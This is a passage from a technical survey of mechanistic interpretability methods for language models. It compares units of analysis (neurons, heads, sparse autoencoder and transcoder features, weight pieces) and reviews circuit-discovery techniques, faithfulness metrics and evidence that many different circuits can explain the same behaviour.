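where v is now the change from the baseline. Consider x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value gives each input 1, although setting x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives x₁ a score of 1 and the pair x₂ and x₃ a score of 2.

The algorithm tests one input against all the others at once and, if it finds an interaction, keeps halving the others to locate it. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to n log n for n inputs, so the method is practical for many inputs. Because nothing interacts across the resulting groups, noising, denoising, integrated gradients and the Shapley value must all agree on each group's score. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) similarly proves that every path gives the same scores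 if a function is a sum of terms that each depend on one input.

However, the method assumes that the function is a sum of parts that share no inputs. If it isn't, as with x₁x₂x₃, all the inputs end up in one group, which Sivill and Flach concede is not a useful explanation. The same happens in both test networks, where the group of a and b scores 1. In a transformer, normalisation divides by the size of the whole residual stream, so a strict test would probably put almost everything in one group. A looser test needs a threshold for how much interaction to ignore, and Sivill and Flach found that the groups could vary a lot with that threshold when features were correlated. The groups also depend on the baseline.

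More fundamentally, the function determines which units to group only after we have chosen the coordinates. In the AND network, a and b interact, but in the coordinates s and d the same function is (s² − d²)/4. This is a sum of one term in s and another in d, so the test would separate s from d.

Other proposals use different evidence to choose the units. Miroshnikov and colleagues group features that carry information about one another in the data. This keeps a and b separate if they are statistically independent, even in the AND network, where their effects are inseparable. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) builds a tree of nested regions from the picture itself and computes Owen values over the tree. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) starts with regions bounded by visible edges, then merges neighbouring regions if the model responds similarly to each when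 an average value replaces the rest of the image. In O-Shap, the baseline therefore helps determine the units as well as their scores.

### When a network favours some axes

A network has a *privileged basis* if something about it makes certain axes special. A purely linear network doesn't. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the example f(x) = xW₁W₂. We can rotate the output of the first layer with a matrix O and undo the rotation in the second:

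f(x) = xW₁O O⁻¹W₂

The versions compute the same function but use different coordinates between the layers, so we can't determine from the function which version has the right units.

A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes on which ReLU acts are special. This is a reason to use neurons as units, and the *Primer* describes them as more likely than other directions to be meaningful on their own.

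The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. If we multiply the stream h by a rotation Q and every matrix that reads it by Qᵀ, the products stay the same:

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically to about 14 decimal places and identifies normalisation as the only obstacle. A common type of normalisation divides the stream by its length, which rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) explains that the transformer's function then stays exactly the same if we apply the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, but the scores of individual stream coordinates would change completely.

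In practice, trained models favour some coordinates of the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the updates to each parameter separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation. A small language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam did not favour any coordinates. An axis can therefore stand out because of the training algorithm, so the fact that it stands out is only weak evidence that it corresponds to anything meaningful.

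Even when the architecture favours an axis, the best unit depends on what we want to know. The OR network's only neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b), so its nonlinearity acts on the sum s and not on d. This makes s a good unit for describing what the network computes. But if a and b are the outputs of two attention heads and we want to know which head we can safely delete, we need to test a and b.

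## Heads, neurons and learned features as units

A language model with 3 billion parameters has several hundred units if we count attention heads and MLP blocks, and a few hundred thousand if we count MLP neurons. Li and Subramani built circuits from both kinds of units for their six tasks and five models, again keeping the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. They then asked whether a circuit recurs from one example to the next, and whether it matters more for its own task than for other tasks.

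To measure recurrence, they calculated what share of each example's top-scoring units belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they took the loss of accuracy from setting the circuit's units to zero and subtracted the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives the median recurrence and average specificity gap for both of their scoring methods.

| Units | Number per model | Recurrence, EAP-IG | Recurrence, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
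|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 to 1,188 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent, but with EAP-IG, zeroing another task's circuit damages a task almost as much on average as zeroing its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits have 17 units in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Zeroing the units that belong to one task's circuit and not another's usually does as much damage to other tasks as to their own. The exception is addition, where zeroing the units exclusive to its circuit removes 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

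Earlier studies took overlap between two circuits as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap heavily here, so the shared units may just be ones every task needs.

Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, in that few neurons recur across a task's examples. In the model with the fewest neurons, the top 10% for one example is about 23,000 neurons, and at a recurrence of 3.9% fewer than 1,000 of them would belong to the task's circuit. Some of this variation between examples may be real, since different sums have different answers, and some may be noise in the scores. Zeroing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) left accuracy on that task unchanged, so not every neuron circuit is important.

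### Learned features

Another drawback of using neurons as units is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic point to *superposition* as a likely reason. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, it has to spread each concept over many neurons.

Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to find better units. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation x in two steps:

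f = g(W x + b)

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant + error

Each fᵢ is the activation of one *learned feature*, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. The function g sets most of the fᵢ to zero. Training keeps the error small while limiting how many features are active at once. There are usually many more features than coordinates in x, so infinitely many sums of this kind would reproduce x exactly, and the limit on active features determines which one we get.

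A *transcoder* imitates a whole MLP block instead of rewriting a single activation. It takes the block's input and predicts the block's output as a sparse sum of directions. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature gets its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones:

features at layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Wₖ xₖ)

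predicted MLP output at layer n: ŷₙ = sum over k ≤ n of Dₖₙ aₖ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Wₖ and Dₖₙ are learned matrices. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active at each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, 235 active at each token, and an error of 21.7%.

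Learned features don't come with names, so researchers label them by looking at the passages of text on which each one is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model* built from learned features. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

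Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so to study a particular prompt they build a *local replacement model*, which they correct to match the original:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the residual stream, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP block with the transcoder's features, plus an *error term* equal to the block's real output minus the predicted one.
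3. For each pair of active features, compute how much the earlier one contributes to the later one.

The results form an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ when the nonlinear parts are frozen. This is gradient times change with a baseline of zero, and it is exact because everything left between the two features is linear. For example, suppose a feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 from one earlier feature, 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 from another, and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is then 0.7, and it is active if 0.7 exceeds its threshold.

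A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features that promote each word's first letter.

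"National" has little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the method freezes and so can't explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the transcoder is, because the error terms make up any difference. A better test of the transcoder is how much of the graph depends on those terms. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

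The local replacement model could also respond to interventions differently from the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. This is high enough to use the graph for generating hypotheses, but an important path still needs its own experiment. The software package *circuit-tracer* builds graphs for models that already have transcoders and can set features to chosen values for such experiments.

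### Reading the same MLP block in two places

Ameisen and colleagues also tried using neurons as units, setting weakly active ones to zero, but both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the simplest control is missing, namely the same gradient-based tracing run with neurons in place of learned features.

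Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement, using Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring neurons. On 40 other pairs, they replaced the activations of the rest with their averages and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

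We can measure an MLP block before its second matrix, where each number is one neuron's activation, or after it, where the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from output coordinates, probably because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the outputs, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

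With integrated gradients, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP. About 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) then preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating just those neurons removed nearly all of it. So part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from where researchers had measured the MLP block, and part from how they had scored the units.

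Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also repeated a better-known case study. In a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for the intermediate step, Texas, and for the answer, Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

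Multiplying each group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that neurons can carry out identifiable steps of the computation. They don't show that the 23 neurons account for all of it, since the researchers chose them by hand from a much longer list and chose the constant separately for each group.

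Learned features may not solve the problem that Li and Subramani found with neurons. When they repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, the specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits recurred only slightly more than the neuron circuits and far less than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. They tested features on only this model because training sparse autoencoders for the other four would have taken too much computation.

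### Transcoder features that are really neurons

The results may be similar partly because many learned features are copies of neurons. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an *encoder* direction, which determines when it is active, and a *decoder* direction, which it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared these directions in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if both of its directions closely match those of the same neuron.

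In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B to find out which features were reliable. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights.

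| Features per transcoder | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest transcoder appeared in both runs. Someone who explains a prediction with the other features could get different units just by retraining the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise that most recurring features are neuron features, which is true at every size except the largest. But the number of other recurring features grows fivefold from the smallest transcoder in the table to the largest, so larger transcoders seem to find some stable structure beyond single neurons.

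They also compared derivatives, which matter because the edges of an attribution graph are computed from them. For the same layer, they computed the matrix of derivatives of the MLP block's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the corresponding matrix for a published transcoder. The similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the other features. A transcoder can therefore predict a block's output well but still predict poorly how that output would respond to a small change in the input.

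Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons. Ablating the features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The best case for learned features concerns narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the passage on which each was most active. That passage contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons. Yet the neurons had an average detection score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. So a neuron can help detect a phrase without being a unit that represents it.

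In another example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were involved, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the different meanings of a neuron, although they are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

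### Patching along one direction

We can also choose a direction in an activation and patch only that. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B along v gives

patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

The patch changes the activation only along v. Distributed alignment search (see the section on baselines) trains v so that the patch has a desired effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

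Their example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output y always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. h₁ varies with x but has no effect on y, while h₂ could affect y but is 0 for every input. If x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch reproduces the output of the x = 5 run without changing h₃, because it uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

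Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They patched at the last token in layer 8, between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the model no longer gives the right name a higher logit than the other name.

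| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one trained direction in the MLP block has a large effect, but patching the whole block slightly helps the right answer. The block's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Removing the direction's component in those dimensions eliminates most of its effect, just as the toy patch depends on h₁. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

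Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the effect is common but reject the name "illusion". They apply the test in the third row of the table to h₃, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction, and it fails. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector brings the output to only 1.8 instead of 5.

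This result depends on whether we rescale the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. If we rescale it, the output becomes 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector that points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). The toy network has only one output, so it is too simple to show whether the test works in GPT-2.

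Wu and colleagues also consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a direction that removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

A third objection is about how the network is divided into units. Wu and colleagues note that linear algebra has no preferred axes, so rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the misleading direction and h₃ swap roles. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy example, but argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. In that case, calling the direction an illusion assumes that the MLP block is a sensible unit.

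The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 itself. In their own search, Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the layer 8 residual stream that worked about 70% of the time, and one among the MLP neurons that worked 4% of the time. They trace the information mainly to layer 8's attention heads. A direction in the heads' combined output worked about 48% of the time, but a direction within any single head never did, so a search that treated each head as a separate unit would have missed it. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

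Patching the whole unit that contains a trained direction takes little compute and provides a check on that direction. If patching the direction alone has a much larger effect than patching the whole unit, some of that effect cancels out or never occurs when the network runs normally.

### Dividing the weights

All the units so far are activations or directions in them. *Parameter decomposition* divides the network's weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training changes the network by changing them.

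Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

For an input x, the first piece outputs U₁ multiplied by the number V₁ · x, so it responds to one direction and adds another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training looks for pieces that meet four requirements:

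- Together with a small remainder, they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any given input.
- We can remove the pieces that don't matter, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement deals with some of the interactions that mislead ordinary ablation. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both may change nothing while removing either one alone does, so both count as important. In the OR network, we could remove a or b but not both, so at least one has to count as important, but the requirement doesn't determine which.

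Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random combinations and ones that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding in GPT-2.

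The decomposition is still rough. Keeping only the pieces that mattered raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the optimiser searched for damaging combinations, a measure of the difference from the original outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

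Scaling is another difficulty, since 67 million parameters is tiny for a language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of inputs.

### What would make one partition better

Bushnaq and colleagues note that without a requirement of simplicity, we could treat the whole network as a single unit. That unit would be perfectly faithful and the same in every analysis, but it would explain nothing. A good partition therefore has to meet several criteria at once, and each can be measured in more than one way.

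*Faithfulness* can mean matching an MLP block's output or preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and trained a linear correction to the block's output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the block's output less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did poorly on both measures, which helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons so much worse.

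Sparsity is difficult to compare because the units differ in size. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can affect every later layer, while a piece of a weight matrix belongs only to that matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues counted active units in three ways, and their method did better than transcoders on all three counts when each was trained in its usual way. The advantage disappeared when they trained the methods for the same objective.

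Readability depends on which activations we look at. In an automated test, the passages that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature. When Shabalin and Piotrowski included weaker activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

Readability can also conflict with faithfulness. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each of which activates the next. A cross-layer transcoder merges them, which makes the graph easier to read. But the single-layer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, and these steps are missing from the merged graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

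*Stability* can mean consistency across different examples of a task or across repeated training of the units. Neurons are automatically stable in the second sense because finding them requires no training, but Li and Subramani's results show that they can still be unstable across examples.

If the scores are supposed to describe the original network, faithfulness has to come first, since otherwise they describe a different network. How much the other criteria matter depends on what the scores are for. Someone monitoring a narrow concept may accept a transcoder feature that wouldn't reappear in another training run, as long as it detects the concept reliably, but someone claiming to have found the model's own mechanism shouldn't accept such a feature.

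## Circuits: one behaviour, many subgraphs

A circuit shows which units feed into which others, which scores for separate units don't. To find one, researchers describe the network as a graph, score its edges, discard most of them and test the subgraph that remains.

In the usual graph of a transformer, the nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. To ablate an edge, we replace the first node's output only in the second node's input, as in path patching.

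Most researchers also treat a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts the resulting edges in GPT-2 small. The heads in layer b, counting from zero, can read from 1 + 13b nodes (the input, plus 12 heads and one MLP block for each earlier layer). The layer's MLP block can also read from its own layer's heads, and the output reads from all 157 other nodes. Over the 12 layers, this gives

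edges into heads: sum of 36 × (1 + 13b) = 31,320

edges into MLP blocks: sum of (13 + 13b) = 1,014

edges into the output: 157

for a total of 32,491. Any subset of these edges is a candidate circuit, so trying them all is impossible.

### Three ways to choose the edges

**Greedy pruning** removes edges one at a time and checks the damage. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known version, ACDC. It starts with the whole graph, H, and works backwards from the output:

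1. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's.
3. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Go on to the next edge, leaving the removed ones out.

The distance is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In symbols, ACDC removes an edge if

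KL(full model, H without the edge) − KL(full model, H) < τ

On the earlier task about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

The order of testing matters because each test depends on what ACDC has already removed. In the OR network, suppose ACDC tests a first. The output stays at 1 without a because b is still in place, so ACDC removes a. Removing b would then change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If ACDC tests b first, the circuit consists of a instead.

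The numbering of the heads in a layer is just as arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled only the order in which ACDC visits the heads. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one.

**Ranking by gradient scores** estimates every edge's effect from a few passes, as in attribution patching, and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. It needs far less computation than ACDC, and its result doesn't depend on the order in which edges are tested. In the OR network, a and b always get equal scores, so the ranking gives no basis for keeping one and dropping the other. But the method scores each edge as if the rest of the network will stay intact, then removes most of the network. The selected edges may not form a connected circuit. *Many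 Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size in Pythia models. In the four larger models, circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%.

**Learned masks** choose all the edges together. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, and carries

m × (its normal value) + (1 − m) × (its replacement)

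Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the behaviour while a penalty pushes them towards zero. At the end, each becomes 0 or 1. This method accounts for how edges work together, but it doesn't resolve ties. In the OR network, any two masks that add up to 1 give the full output at the same penalty, so the random starting values determine which input is kept.

### Testing what is left

Two tests are standard. Here, m(C) is the metric when only the edges in circuit C work normally, m(rest) is the metric when only the other edges do, and m(all) is the metric for the full model.

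faithfulness = m(C) / m(all)

completeness: m(rest) should fall to the level of guessing

Completeness here means that the parts of the network outside the circuit could not produce the behaviour on their own. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which requires attribution scores to add up.

| Circuit | OR: m(C) | OR: m(rest) | AND: m(C) | AND: m(rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
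| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, *a* alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, while in the AND network it passes the completeness test but fails the faithfulness test. In both networks, only the pair passes both tests. ACDC returns the smaller circuit for OR because it never checks what the discarded edges can do.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to recover 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Ablating with values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every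 token position.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. On some individual prompts, the IOI circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

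Some of these differences come from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny compiled transformer that outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing and leaves the edge out of the circuit, whereas replacing it with zero destroys the position information and puts the edge in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had searched using values from other inputs but taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and their methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

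Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which can include many edges that the method rejected. More recently, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised the accuracy of one set of circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

### Small networks with many explanations

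Even if everyone agrees on the metric, the ablation and the graph, more than one circuit could still pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Of all the subgraphs, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly when run as networks of their own. The neurons in each of these circuits can be read as logic gates that fit their activations, and there were about 536 ways to do this per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. These readings can describe quite different algorithms. For example, we can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

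The count of 85 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a circuit with one superfluous edge counts as another circuit. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

It is unclear what this implies for language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. Language models also use the same weights for many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

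### Accurate circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They learned a mask for the IOI task, then learned a second one with an extra penalty for reusing edges from the first. They set everything outside the circuit to zero.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits passed both tests. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, and when Chen and colleagues ran the model without the edges of one circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

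Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found this way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has many coexisting mechanisms, none of them privileged. However, those 11 edges alone selected the right name over 90% of the time, so they look like a tiny common core. This core may also explain how two nearly separate circuits can both be complete, since removing either one also removes the core.

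Three of these 11 edges form a circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", in the full model. In this circuit, the head probably attends equally to the whole prompt because it has no input to steer its attention. It lowers the logits of the names it attends to, so it would lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

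A circuit that is accurate with over 95% of the edges set to zero might contribute little when the model runs normally, because zeroing that many edges puts the model in a very unusual state.

The three edges do matter to the full model, though. Removing any one of them leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing one edge at a time would have missed all three, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, which removing one edge already breaks, so the drop after removing a second must involve other routes.

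How many circuits pass also depends on how strict the test is. Choosing between two names is an easy test, and when masks were trained only on the names, the two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When Chen and colleagues instead trained masks to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### Groups of neurons that each suffice

Yavuz tested for alternatives within a single group of neurons. His second study uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its answer to this kind of question from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires, and whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

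He used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and patched in the values they took when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3, 10 of 11 for Llama 3.2 and 8 of 10 for Gemma 3, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

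A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in Qwen3, eight in Llama 3.2 and seven in Gemma 3. On some other questions, one neuron was enough. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each suffice |
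|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The neurons' effects roughly added up, and addition alone can produce separate sufficient subsets, even if the neurons are not backups for one another. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between the two answers by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each change it. If the margin is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven share at least two.

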